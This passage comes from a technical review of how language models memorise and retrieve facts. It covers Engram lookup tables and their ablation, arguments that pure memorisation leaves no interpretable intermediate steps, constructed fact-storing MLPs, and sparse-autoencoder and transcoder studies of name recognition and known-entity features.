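| PopQA (facts, many about obscure entities) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 70.1 | 73.8 | 76.4 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |

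The model with a table did better than the same-size model without one on every benchmark in the paper. (The MMLU gain is 3.4 points in the abstract but 3.0 in the results table.) The gains are smaller on the two tests of plain factual recall than on reasoning, which makes sense if experts store facts about as well as table rows do. Replacing experts with a table would then mostly change where the facts are stored. Cheng and colleagues attribute the gains in reasoning to the layers that the table frees for other work.

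A table can replace only part of a model. In smaller models with about 10 billion parameters, loss was lowest when the table held roughly 20% of the parameters not used for a given token, falling to 1.711 from 1.725 with no table. Giving the table 60% only matched the model with no table, and larger shares did worse.

### Switching the table off

Cheng and colleagues then set the table's output to zero in the finished model. On factual benchmarks, the model kept 29–44% of its original score, with TriviaQA the lowest. On reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text, it kept 81–93%.

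The paper concludes that the table is the model's main store of facts. The model clearly depends on the table for recall, since its score falls from 50.7 to about 15 (29% of the original) when the table is removed. But a model that never had a table scores 48.8, so most of these facts don't need one, and the model with a table learned to rely on it.

The result would also look much the same if the table's rows only identified the entity and later layers held the facts, as Yona and colleagues propose for entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B. Without the table, those layers would not receive the signal that identifies the entity, and recall would collapse just as badly. Reading tasks would suffer less because the model can copy an answer from the text without recalling anything about the entity.

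### Where the gate opens

In the examples that Cheng and colleagues show, the gate opens at the end of names such as "Alexander the Great" and "the Milky Way", set phrases such as "By the way", and Chinese idioms and historical names. The model computes eight gate values per token, because each of the two Engram modules writes to four parallel residual streams. However, the researchers displayed the gates that best matched such patterns, and they note that not all gates are interpretable.

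*Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides more systematic evidence from a later DeepSeek model. In "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?", one gate is 0.035 on "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 on the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". Across 4,000 questions, rows for very common pairs of tokens accounted for 32% of the pair lookups in the first module, but under 4% when the lookups were weighted by the gate and the size of the retrieved vectors.

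The same row can also affect the model in one sentence and hardly affect it in another, even though the lookup itself doesn't depend on context. For "a good", the sum of the squared gate values was about 57 times as large in "key to a good holiday" as in "there is a good and clear reason".

### Do the early layers have less to do?

Cheng and colleagues give evidence that the table saves the model some early processing. They converted the vectors at each layer into next-token predictions and measured how far these were from the model's final predictions. Models with tables were closer to their final predictions than models without them, especially in the early layers.

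Second, they compared the two same-size models at the last tokens of named entities, measuring how similarly the models' vectors arrange the same examples. Layer 5 of the model with a hash table was most similar to about layer 12 of the model without one.

The table therefore seems to put the model several layers ahead at names. But similar vectors can come from different computations, so this doesn't show how the ordinary model computes its version by layer 12. Ablating early MLP layers in both models would be a more direct test. If the table takes over their computation, removing one of these layers should impair factual recall less in the model with the table.

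The best position for the table fits the idea that this work normally happens early. In a 12-layer model with a single Engram module, the loss was lowest with the module at the second layer and rose at deeper layers. Cheng and colleagues explain that the first layer was worse than the second because the gate has little context before the first round of attention.

The example "Diana, Princess of Wales" shows what the table leaves to the other layers. If each word is one token, a lookup on the last three tokens uses only "Princess of Wales", so it returns the same result for "Catherine, Princess of Wales". The table can supply the title, which the ordinary model reaches by about layer 4, but information about "Diana" has to come from the convolution or from attention.

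### Released models with tables, and one that stopped using its table

At least two released models have tables of this kind. DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes two Engram modules that look up strings of two, three and four tokens. The Qwen team's report *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes a single table layer in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Chen and colleagues measured the effect of setting every table row in these models to zero.

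| | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the tables | 196 billion | 51 billion |
| Parameters elsewhere | 552 billion | 125 billion |
| PopQA score | 52.4% | 39.6% |
| PopQA score with all rows at zero | 15.6% | 26.7% |

DeepSeek's model lost about 70% of its score and Qwen's lost about 33%. The DeepSeek model's answers were still well formed but factually wrong. Reducing its tables to about one bit per number lowered its score by 6.2 points on questions about the most obscure quarter of subjects but by only 1.5 points on the best-known quarter, so the rows seem to matter most for rare names.

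The Qwen team found that larger tables kept lowering the loss, but benchmark scores levelled off. A larger table can apparently keep improving next-token prediction without making the model noticeably better at answering questions.

A table doesn't always help. *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) describes two smaller models, built by a single researcher, whose gates closed during training. Deleting the 1.77-billion-parameter table from the larger of the two changed its loss by less than 0.001.

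Most layers of these models contain short convolutions, which can join neighbouring tokens and might have helped make the table redundant. They can't be the full explanation, because Qwen3.8-Flash-Next also has short convolutions in most of its layers and still uses its table. Vollmer's training code also used a different optimiser from the one intended, which may have affected how the table learned. Still, the result shows that a model can learn to work without its lookup table.

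### How much harm do collisions do?

Collisions are unavoidable. After merging, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has about 99,000 token IDs, which form nearly 10 billion possible pairs. Each table has about 16 million rows, or about one for every 600 possible pairs. Most of these pairs never occur in text, but there are far more possible sequences of three and four tokens.

Lin (2026), in *A Collision-Free Hot-Tier Extension for Engram-Style Conditional Memory*, tested whether removing some collisions helps. Lin gave the 100,000 most frequent pairs and the 100,000 most frequent triples their own rows and shrank the remaining tables to keep the model the same size. The loss was 4.480 with these reserved rows and 4.481 without them, a difference much smaller than the variation between training runs.

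Lin suggests that collisions may even help by discouraging the model from memorising quirks of particular phrases, but did not test this directly. The experiment used a small model and only 82 million tokens of text. It also protected only frequent phrases from collisions, and in the larger models these matter less to the output than rare names do, so a collision between two rare names could still be harmful.

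Lin found the opposite pattern in the gate, which opened more for frequent phrases. It also opened most where the model's predictions were worst, which Lin interprets as a fault in how the gate learns. But the table could still be improving those predictions, since the word after a common phrase such as "of the" is hard to guess anyway. Comparing the loss at the same positions with and without the table would show whether it helps. The bias toward frequent phrases was shrinking by the end of Lin's short training run, so it may occur only early in training.

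### What the tables imply about ordinary models

Engram shows that looking up short strings is useful to a language model, and that a separate component can take over part of this work. This doesn't establish that ordinary MLP layers use hashing, because a table would save just as much work if early layers recognised names with shared AND neurons and no hashing stage.

Some of the benefit may not require stored phrases. In *NGM*, Qu, Dong and colleagues (2026) averaged the ordinary embeddings of the last few tokens and added the result at a few layers of already trained models, with a gate based on cosine similarity. This method needs no table or further training. It raised the average over ten benchmarks by 1.0–1.7 points in six Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models, though PopQA rose by at most 0.3. An average of embeddings can't distinguish Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan from the swapped names, so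 this gain must come from something other than recognising whole names. Giving later layers the embeddings of nearby tokens again may be enough. Part of Engram's gain could have the same source, although its large effect on factual recall suggests that its rows contain much more than information about nearby tokens.

Engram's hashing also differs from that of Pythia's early layers because its hash functions are fixed before training and treat real and invented names alike. This is close to the strong hypothesis that the Pythia experiments ruled out. In Engram's table, only the rows contain knowledge, not the row numbers, while Pythia's early layers build up information about the sport as they separate names.

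| | Engram | Early MLP layers in Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| What determines the hash | Token IDs and fixed constants | Trained weights |
| Known and unknown names | Same procedure | Known names give longer outputs |
| Names that share a token | Separate rows, apart from collisions | Vectors that still overlap after layer 6 |
| Where lookup starts | At the row | No clear boundary |

A fixed hash also has the disadvantage that a misspelt name leads to different rows, and nothing in the hash makes their contents similar to those for the correct spelling. Trained layers can avoid this. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, most misspellings of "Barack Obama" activated the same top neuron. Engram's merging step helps with capital letters and accents, but not with a missing letter.

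*Lngram* (2026) falls between these two designs. It computes row numbers from the model's hidden states instead of from token IDs, so training can influence which inputs share a row. Chen and colleagues report that this improves results at the same number of parameters. This suggests that a data-dependent hash can be better than a fixed one, so training might favour data-dependent hashes in ordinary layers too.

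### Are table rows easier to interpret than neurons?

One advantage of rows over neurons is that anyone with the hash functions can list every string in a body of text that leads to a given row, without running the model. To find out what activates an MLP neuron, researchers have to run the model on many examples, and they may still miss some cases.

Knowing which strings use a row doesn't explain what the row contains. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the lookup at "Jordan" retrieves 48 rows, because each of two modules retrieves eight rows for the two-token string ending there, eight for the three-token string and eight for the four-token string. Other strings share many of those rows. The longer strings include the text before the name, so "of Michael Jordan" and "is Michael Jordan" use partly different rows. A row is therefore more like one of the shared neurons in the single-step hypothesis than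 an entry for a person.

In *EngramEdit*, Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026) changed a model's answers by altering only table rows. When they simply trained the rows used at the end of the subject's name, the model gave the new fact for 99.0% of the original prompts but only 59.1% of paraphrases, because different wording can make the model look up different rows.

Their own method generates several phrasings of the fact and finds one change to the retrieved vector that produces the new answer in all of them. It then spreads this change over the rows involved, making smaller changes to rows that many other strings are likely to use. The edits worked for 99.5% of the original prompts and 97.0% of unseen paraphrases, and the score on unrelated facts fell only from 86.8% to 85.2%.

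The table's rows can carry facts, and researchers can change those facts with few side effects. But a successful edit doesn't prove that the original fact was in the rows. Adding a strong enough signal for a new employer at someone's name could override the old answer even if the old fact is stored in a later layer.

The combined value vector for a whole name is probably better to study than a single row, because the model adds up all the rows' contributions before using them. Researchers could compute this vector directly from the table for each athlete in the Pythia dataset and fit a linear probe for the athlete's sport. If the probe succeeded on athletes it had not seen, and did better than one fitted to the sum of the name's token embeddings, the table would contain the sport itself in a form shared across players. If it failed, the rows might only identify the athlete, or they might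 store the sport differently for each player.

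## Does pure memorisation leave intermediate steps to interpret?

Engram's lookup has readable steps because people designed them. Google DeepMind looked for readable steps in Pythia's MLP layers and found none. In the fourth post of its series, it argues that there may have been none to find, because there is no reason for them to form in a network that only memorises.

### The argument

In a pure memorisation task, the examples a network has already seen don't help with new ones, except by showing how common each answer is. For example, knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers doesn't help predict which team Donovan Mitchell plays for. In a generalisation task, such as recognising handwritten digits, the network can learn rules from past examples that also apply to new ones.

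A microfeature is a property of one example or a few closely related ones, such as "is Michael Jordan". A macrofeature is a property that many examples share, such as "first name is George". A macrofeature is relevant to a task if it helps to predict the answer. With these terms, the argument runs as follows:

1. In a pure memorisation task, no macrofeature of the input predicts the answer. If one did, the network could use it to guess the answers for new examples.
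2. On a finite set of inputs, anything the network computes along the way amounts to a weighted list of microfeatures, with one number per example.
3. Such a list has a simpler description only if it matches a macrofeature.
4. Any macrofeature it matched would be irrelevant to the answer, and the network doesn't need irrelevant macrofeatures to do the task.
5. So the intermediate states have no simpler description than the lists themselves, and the only complete explanation of the lookup is the full table of inputs and answers.

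The argument excludes features that depend on the answer, such as "plays basketball", because the network doesn't have them until it looks up the answer. Nanda and colleagues point out that a half-finished lookup can still contain a noisy version of the answer, since each layer adds part of the final output. The gradual rise in probe accuracy across Pythia's layers fits this.

### Three neurons and four names

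Suppose we flip a coin to assign each of four names a colour, and a network with three neurons has memorised the colours. The network adds the activations of neurons 1 and 3, subtracts that of neuron 2, and outputs "red" if the total is positive.

| Name | Colour | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | red | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Tim Duncan | blue | 1 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
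| George Brett | red | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Derek Jeter | blue | 2 | 3 | 0 | −1 |

Neuron 1 is then exactly

$$4 \cdot \text{is\_Michael\_Jordan} + 1 \cdot \text{is\_Tim\_Duncan} + 0 \cdot \text{is\_George\_Brett} + 2 \cdot \text{is\_Derek\_Jeter}$$

and the other two neurons have lists of the same kind. No single neuron separates red from blue. Someone could look for a property that Michael Jordan and Derek Jeter share, because neuron 1 is most active on them, but the coin flips gave the network no reason to represent one. Training only had to find three lists whose total has the right sign for every name.

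Networks that generalise also consist of such lists. Google DeepMind gives the example of a neuron in an image classifier that detects a vertical edge on the left. Its activations on a set of images form a list, but "vertical edge on the left" describes that list far more briefly. The argument therefore depends on the claim that a memorising network's lists have no such short descriptions.

### Kinds of order the argument leaves open

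A network with one neuron per person would be easy to interpret. Each neuron would represent a microfeature, such as "is Michael Jordan", and the network would have a clear intermediate step, identifying the person before retrieving the facts. Explaining why "is Michael Jordan" leads to basketball would still take a table entry, but the explanation would include this step as well as the input and the answer. The entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B may work roughly like this for some famous names.

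Whether "is Michael Jordan" is a microfeature also depends on what counts as an example. It applies to one entry in a list of athletes, but to thousands of sentences in ordinary text, where it often helps to predict what comes next. The alignment researcher Lawrence Chan calls it a macrofeature in a comment on the post by Nanda and colleagues. On that view, the argument covers the step from a name's tokens to the person, but not what the model does after identifying the person.

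A network's overall organisation could also be understandable even if none of its individual neurons were. Google DeepMind suggests that the network might resemble bagging, a technique that combines many weak classifiers trained on different samples of the data. If 101 neurons each favour the right one of two answers 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 98% of the time. This would explain the network's accuracy without assigning a meaning to any neuron. The simplest version of this idea conflicts with the finding that later MLP layers in Pythia depend on the output of earlier ones. Google DeepMind also doubts that knowing about such an arrangement would be very useful in practice.

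Memorised examples can also have a regular geometry. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to compress inputs with 10,000 possible features into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When a network was trained on only a few examples, a plot of its feature directions was a messy scatter, but the training examples formed a regular polygon with one corner per example. With much more data, the networks instead represented five of the general features as a pentagon and largely ignored the rest.

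The polygons were clearest when the examples were nearly orthogonal and of similar length, properties that hashing would give to names. The polygons show how a network can keep memorised examples apart, but they don't show how it attaches an arbitrary answer to each one, because these networks only had to reproduce their inputs.

### Do memorising networks store each example separately?

Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained image classifiers on 50,000 pictures with random labels. Twenty networks with different random starting weights agreed almost perfectly on the training pictures. On new pictures, they disagreed increasingly as each became more confident. This fits the view that the task doesn't determine how a network memorises it, so an explanation of one network's neurons might not apply to another.

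But the networks don't seem to learn each example independently. Attri and Guth found that the number of passes $t$ through the data needed for 95% training accuracy falls as the number of examples $n$ grows:

$$t = a + \frac{b}{n}$$

For random labels, this formula gives about 59 passes with 3,125 pictures and 36 with all 50,000. The effect also appeared when the researchers replaced the pictures with random pixels, so it doesn't require features that natural images share.

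This could reflect a fixed start-up period rather than stored examples helping one another. At a fixed batch size, the number of training updates is proportional to $n \times t$, which equals $an + b$. The formula therefore describes a fixed number of start-up updates plus a constant number per example. The value of $b$ was almost the same for true labels, random labels and random pixels, as we would expect if it mostly measured the length of the start-up period. Attri and Guth leave the mechanism open, and they studied image networks, not language models.

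Facts that share entities pose a stronger challenge to the argument. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained models to memorise which points in a graph are neighbours. In one graph, many separate paths of equal length start from a central point. Models trained only on pairs of neighbours gave the two ends of a path more similar embeddings than points on different paths, although those two ends never appeared together.

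These models could have used a plain lookup table instead. In small graphs, the models still memorised the pairs when the researchers froze the embeddings so that the points couldn't be rearranged. In wide models, a plain lookup formed within two training steps, while the geometry took about 100. For sparse graphs, the two methods needed similar amounts of storage.

The feature "is on path 7" depends on the memorised pairs, so it can't reveal a connection the model has never seen. The models form it anyway, which counts against the assumption that a memorising network represents only what the task requires.

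It matters less for unconnected facts, for which Noroozizadeh and colleagues accept that the plain lookup view is enough. A graph linking athletes to their sports would have three sports with athletes attached to each, so the only groups to discover would be the sports themselves. Facts about teams, leagues and cities connect in more ways and leave more room for this kind of structure.

### Rules of thumb in real facts

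Few real tasks are pure memorisation. Google DeepMind describes an intermediate kind, memorisation with rules of thumb, in which past examples help somewhat but perfect accuracy requires memorising exceptions. For English plurals, for example, adding "s" is usually right, but a model has to memorise "children".

Names give similar hints through distinctive surnames and cultural origins. Saynova and colleagues collected 8,352 confident predictions by GPT-2 XL about invented people and linked each prediction to a single shortcut. One kind of shortcut is to infer from the form of the name "Kye Ji-Su" that the person is a South Korean citizen. Another is to answer "London" for "Adam Doe was born in" because that city often follows those words.

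Facts can also predict one another. Suppose a model has to memorise the colour (red or blue) and shape (cross or circle) of 1,000 points. Stored separately, colour and shape take 1,000 bits each. If 95% of blue points are circles and 95% of red points are crosses, a model that has already looked up the colour needs only about 286 more bits for the shape, so using colour as an intermediate step can save storage. A model could likewise look up an athlete's league first and infer the sport from it, although the nine-fact test on Michael Jordan showed little sign of this in Pythia.

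Google DeepMind accepts that it makes sense to look for macrofeatures behind such rules, so the argument applies only to what the rules don't explain. For the Pythia athletes, they leave a large part unexplained, since linear probes on the summed name tokens were often wrong about new names.

### Toy networks with random labels

To remove such hints altogether, Nanda and colleagues trained small networks of one or two MLP layers to map pairs of integers to fixed, random binary labels. Each pair stands in for a first name and surname. The researchers know every fact the network has to store and can generate as many as they like, which also avoids the shortage of facts in the Pythia study.

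The toy networks were no easier to interpret. The team found no meaningful intermediate states and no internal sparsity, so it could not trace an answer to a few neurons.

The team never published these experiments in full. Chan noticed that the fourth post, which was supposed to cover them, contained no trained networks, and asked whether part of it was missing. In January 2024, Chan added that the researchers had privately confirmed running several such experiments and leaving them out because the results were "uniformly negative".

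We can't tell how thorough the search was without knowing the networks' sizes or the methods the team tried. The results are some evidence that random facts leave no obvious structure, but a different method might find structure.

### A memorising network with a known design

Another approach is to build a network that memorises arbitrary facts and examine its intermediate states. In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) calculate the weights of such a network instead of training it.

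They use a gated MLP, in which each neuron multiplies two numbers. One is a linear function of the input. The other, the gate, is a linear function followed by an activation function such as the ReLU. In the simplest version, the inputs are pairs of items, much like Google DeepMind's integer pairs. The vector for a pair has 1 in the position of its first item, −1 in the position of its second and 0 everywhere else.

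The network has one neuron per item. The gate of the "Michael" neuron is the ReLU of the "Michael" entry, so it is 1 when "Michael" comes first and 0 otherwise. The neuron's other weights store the answers for every name that starts with "Michael", with their signs reversed to cancel the −1 in the input. If the random labels are 1 for "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan" and −1 for "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan", no linear function of the summed tokens can separate the two groups.

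| Name | Open gate | "Michael" neuron | "Tim" neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | Michael | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Michael Duncan | Michael | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Tim Jordan | Tim | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Tim Duncan | Tim | 0 | 1 | 1 |

This network only memorises, yet it has a readable intermediate step. The first name selects a row of the table, and the surname selects an entry in that row. "First name is Michael" is an irrelevant macrofeature, since half of the Michaels have each label, but the network can't work without it. This contradicts step 4 of the argument, that a memorising network doesn't need irrelevant macrofeatures. Google DeepMind concluded that such features reveal little about the lookup in Pythia, but in this design the network uses the first name to find the label.

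A full explanation of the network still has to include all its answers, so the argument is right that it can't be much shorter than the table. But it can also describe how the table is arranged and how the network finds an entry.

The general version works for almost any set of input vectors but is harder to interpret. Dugan and colleagues choose the gate weights at random. Once those weights are fixed, the output is a linear function of the remaining weights, so each fact gives one linear equation. With enough neurons, the equations can be solved for the remaining weights.

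Solving the equations gives a group of neurons that outputs one number per input. Several such groups produce a short list of numbers that encodes the answer, and a final matrix expands this code into a full vector. Dugan and colleagues choose this matrix at random too, and compute each code by multiplying the desired output by the matrix's transpose. Random projections roughly preserve the angles between vectors, so the right answer still gets the highest score if the code is long enough.

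If this network stored the athletes' sports, every baseball player would have the same code, so the code is a compressed form of the answer. That is consistent with the argument. The neurons before it have no short descriptions, because their gates are random and their other weights depend on all the facts at once. The researchers know exactly how the network works because they calculated its weights, but someone who saw only the activations would probably find them as opaque as those of the toy networks.

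### Do trained networks use this design?

Dugan and colleagues found that, in both their networks and trained ones, the number of parameters needed for a given set of facts depends closely on how tightly the answer vectors cluster. This suggests that both kinds of network have to keep similar answers apart, but they might do so in different ways.

For evenly spread vectors, the constructed networks also needed about 20 times as many parameters as trained MLPs. Using training to find both the code and the weights that produce it reduced this to about four times. A short code is therefore compatible with fairly efficient storage, but a network trained without this constraint may not use one. We could test this by checking whether a trained MLP's output matrix is close to low rank, since everything in the constructed network passes through a few numbers.

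The setting also differs from Pythia's. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues had to modify a one-layer transformer before it would use their MLPs reliably, as they explain in their plain-language account, *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*. Among other changes, they removed the residual connections so that information couldn't bypass the MLP. In Pythia, the lookup runs through five MLP layers that all add to a residual stream.

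A follow-up seems at first to close the gap. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, prove that an MLP's output on any input $z$ equals a weighted sum of its outputs $y_i$ on $F$ stored examples $x_i$:

$$\text{MLP}(z) = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{i=1}^{F} y_i\,K(x_i, z)$$

The function $K$ measures how similarly the network's neurons respond to two inputs. When $z$ is a stored name, its own term provides the signal, and the terms for other names add interference.

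This holds for both trained and constructed MLPs, and for networks that generalise, so it can't show which design a network uses. The proof also requires at least as many examples as neurons, but each Pythia MLP layer has several times as many neurons as the athlete dataset has names. Garcia and colleagues leave applying the work to pretrained language models for future research.

### Which uses of interpretability survive

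Chan thinks large models do some pure memorisation, and gives canary strings as an example. These are unique, meaningless strings that people put in documents to check later whether a model has trained on those documents. Some models can reproduce these strings, even though one part of a random string doesn't help to predict the next. Chan adds that if models hash and look up facts, there may in the worst case be no interesting features to recover.

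Chan hopes that no important reasoning depends mainly on this kind of memorisation. Researchers might then recognise the circuits that use the facts behind a dangerous capability, even if they couldn't explain how the model retrieves those facts or list them all. Nanda and colleagues similarly recommend treating the early layers as a black box that produces multi-token embeddings, and studying what those embeddings represent. They acknowledge that without understanding the lookup, researchers can't easily verify that they have found every fact it adds. As a partial check, researchers could replace the embeddings with versions containing only the facts they know about and measure how much worse the model's predictions become.

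Editing facts may not require readable steps either. Dugan and colleagues replaced the entire MLP in a one-layer transformer with another MLP trained on different facts. The transformer gave the new facts without further training, and its loss on other text rose by only about 3%. Such a swap is much easier when one removable part holds all the facts than in a model like Pythia, where the layers that hold facts also have other functions.

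Google DeepMind suggests asking why a model gives an answer instead of how it computes the answer. Influence functions, for example, estimate which training documents made an answer more likely. For a network trained directly on a list of facts, they would only identify entries in that list. A language model picks up facts while learning to predict text, so the documents that influenced its answer could be more informative.

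Chan also doubted that sparse autoencoders would solve the problem. A large enough one would probably find a feature for Michael Jordan, but Chan was unsure what it could find in a canary string with no internal structure.

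## Describing name lookup with learned sparse features

Researchers who doubt that single neurons are the right units for describing a language model can train a second network to find better ones. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a short list of features from a large dictionary. A transcoder uses the same kind of list to approximate an MLP layer's output from its input. Both can produce a readable feature for Michael Jordan, but a dictionary with one feature per name would only restate the lookup table.

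### Decomposing an activation or a layer

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation $x$ and computes

$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad x \approx \sum_j a_j\, d_j + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $a_j$ is the activation of feature $j$, and $d_j$ is the feature's fixed direction. The function $\sigma$ is usually a ReLU or a JumpReLU, which outputs zero below a learned threshold and leaves larger values unchanged. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises active features, so only a small fraction of the dictionary is active on any one token.

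A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce the MLP layer's output from its input. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, describes this as a switch from modelling representation to modelling computation. The switch seems to help. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compared the two methods on a model whose true features were known in advance. The transcoder's output vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, against 0.465 for the sparse autoencoder's.

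In an idealised case, a sparse autoencoder applied at "Jordan" before the lookup finds two features, "first name is Michael" and "surname is Jordan". Applied again after the lookup, it also finds "is Michael Jordan" and "plays basketball". Neither set of features shows how the layers in between compute the second set from the first. Google DeepMind gave this reason for expecting sparse autoencoders not to solve the Pythia problem. If the features don't correspond to neurons, connecting the two sets requires understanding every neuron in the layer.

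A transcoder can link the name "Michael Jordan" to facts about him with one feature, which works like the AND neuron described earlier. The feature is active only when the "Michael" and "Jordan" directions are both present, and its output vector then adds the "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player" directions to the residual stream.

A transcoder feature can't recognise every basketball player directly from summed tokens, though, because the four-name argument applies to it as it does to a neuron. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) make the same argument about arithmetic. A feature for "the sum is 5" that is active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The model therefore needs an intermediate step. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, the researchers found features that work like entries in an addition table.

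### When a feature only restates the table

One of those arithmetic features responds when the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9, and it promotes answers that end in 5. It applies to 100 of the 10,000 addition problems with two numbers below 100, including 36 + 59. A hundred such features would cover the last digit of all 10,000.

A "Michael Jordan" feature covers only one name, so each additional athlete needs a separate feature. We can see which tokens activate the Jordan feature and which facts it adds, but nothing about the tokens explains why the sport is basketball rather than baseball.

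Suppose a model can recall facts about a million people, places and works. The Qwen3 transcoders in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 features per layer, so even if every feature stood for one entity, a single layer's dictionary would cover only about a sixth of them. Researchers could train a larger dictionary, but each transcoder feature has one input vector and one output vector, like a neuron, so a million features would take up about 20 times as much space as the 50,000 neurons in Pythia's five lookup layers. Such a dictionary could be useful for checking individual facts, but it wouldn't explain how 50,000 neurons can look up a million entities.

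### Features for known and unknown names

Some features apply to many names at once. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) used existing sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models to look for features that indicate whether a model knows anything about an entity. They collected basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and tested the models on attributes of each. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two attributes right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the rest.

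Each feature's score was the share of known entities on which it was active at the last token of the name, minus the same share for unknown entities. A feature active on 80% of known names and 10% of unknown names would score 0.7. Features were ranked by their lowest score across the four types of entity, so a feature that separated known from unknown names only for athletes would rank low.

In Gemma 2 2B, the top "known" feature was active on LeBron James, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine". The top "unknown" feature was active on the made-up player Wilson Brown, "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". It was also active on "Michael Joordan", so adding one letter to a famous name can be enough to activate it.

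These features affect whether the model refuses to answer. Ferrando and colleagues put 100 questions about unknown entities to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Strengthening the "unknown" feature raised the refusal rate to almost 100% for all four types of entity, and strengthening the "known" feature lowered it slightly. The vector they added was about twice as long as the residual stream itself, so this shows that the direction can cause refusals but not how much it normally contributes to them. Removing the "unknown" direction from every matrix that writes to the residual stream is a better test of its normal contribution, and it made refusals much rarer. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

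The features also affect the attention heads that extract facts. Two such heads in Gemma 2 2B attend more to known names than to unknown ones, and adding the "unknown" direction to a known name reduces their attention to it. This resembles Google DeepMind's guess that MLP 1 in Pythia may help later heads detect that a name belongs to an athlete.

I'd expect

 a person to find "the model knows this entity" much easier to use than a million separate entries. But it describes the result of a lookup, not the steps inside it. The separation scores in Gemma 2 2B peaked only around layer 9, which fits this reading. To tell that Wilson Brown is unfamiliar, the model still has to distinguish that name from all the names it has stored.

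### Tracing the path to "basketball"

Ameisen and colleagues tried to trace recall in an 18-layer model from the prompt to the answer. They used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They replaced the MLPs with these features and drew an attribution graph for each prompt, with nodes for tokens, active features and possible outputs. A link's strength is the source feature's activation times a weight, and the effects are additive because the researchers hold the attention patterns fixed. Error nodes represent whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce, and have no inputs or interpretation.

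On the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model gave "basketball" a probability of 65%. The graph has two main paths: one starts from "plays" and "sport" and promotes sports in general, while the other starts from the name and promotes basketball while suppressing football. Ablating the features at the start of either path had a large effect on the answer and a much smaller one on the other path, as the graph predicts.

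The features at "Jordan" itself are more mixed. The researchers put several kinds into one group, including some that respond to "Michael", some for other celebrities, and some with several unrelated meanings. One of these is more active on the word "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan". The group also contains a layer-1 feature that already identifies the pair "Michael Jordan".

The "Michael Jordan" feature at layer 1 may stand for computation that the model spreads over several layers, so it isn't clear evidence for single-step recognition, even though layer 1 is the first layer of this model with an MLP. Cross-layer transcoders tend to shift computation into early layers. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a seven-step path of Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version merged them into features at layer 1.

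A good deal of the computation also remains unexplained.

| Measure for the largest cross-layer transcoders | Result |
|---|---|
| Same top next token as the original 18-layer model | 50% of test prompts |
| Reconstruction error, 18-layer model | about 11.5% |
| Reconstruction error, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.7% |
| Influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens, in one example graph | 61% |

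The first figure comes from fairly hard prompts, where the original model was right but less than 80% confident. In the last row, the other 39% of the influence starts in error nodes. With separate transcoders for each layer, only 37% of the influence traces back to the tokens.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million features, in the companion paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They estimate that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

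One successful case compares Michael Jordan with an unknown name, Michael Batkin. When a user asks which sport Batkin plays, the model apologises, and "can't answer" features are active. These features seem to be on by default in conversations. For Jordan, features specific to him activate "known entity" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features. Activating the known-entity features on the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. This agrees with what Ferrando and colleagues found by a different method. However, here too the interventions had to be strong, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse to answer about Jordan.

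A model can also recognise a name without having the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a well-known one that he did not write. Some known-entity features were active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer.

Features explain more when a question chains facts together. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model activates Texas features before it answers "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced those with California features, the answer became "Sacramento". Texas is a real intermediate step between two lookups, but the graph doesn't explain how the model stores the link from Dallas to Texas.

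### Can a transcoder invent a memorised fact?

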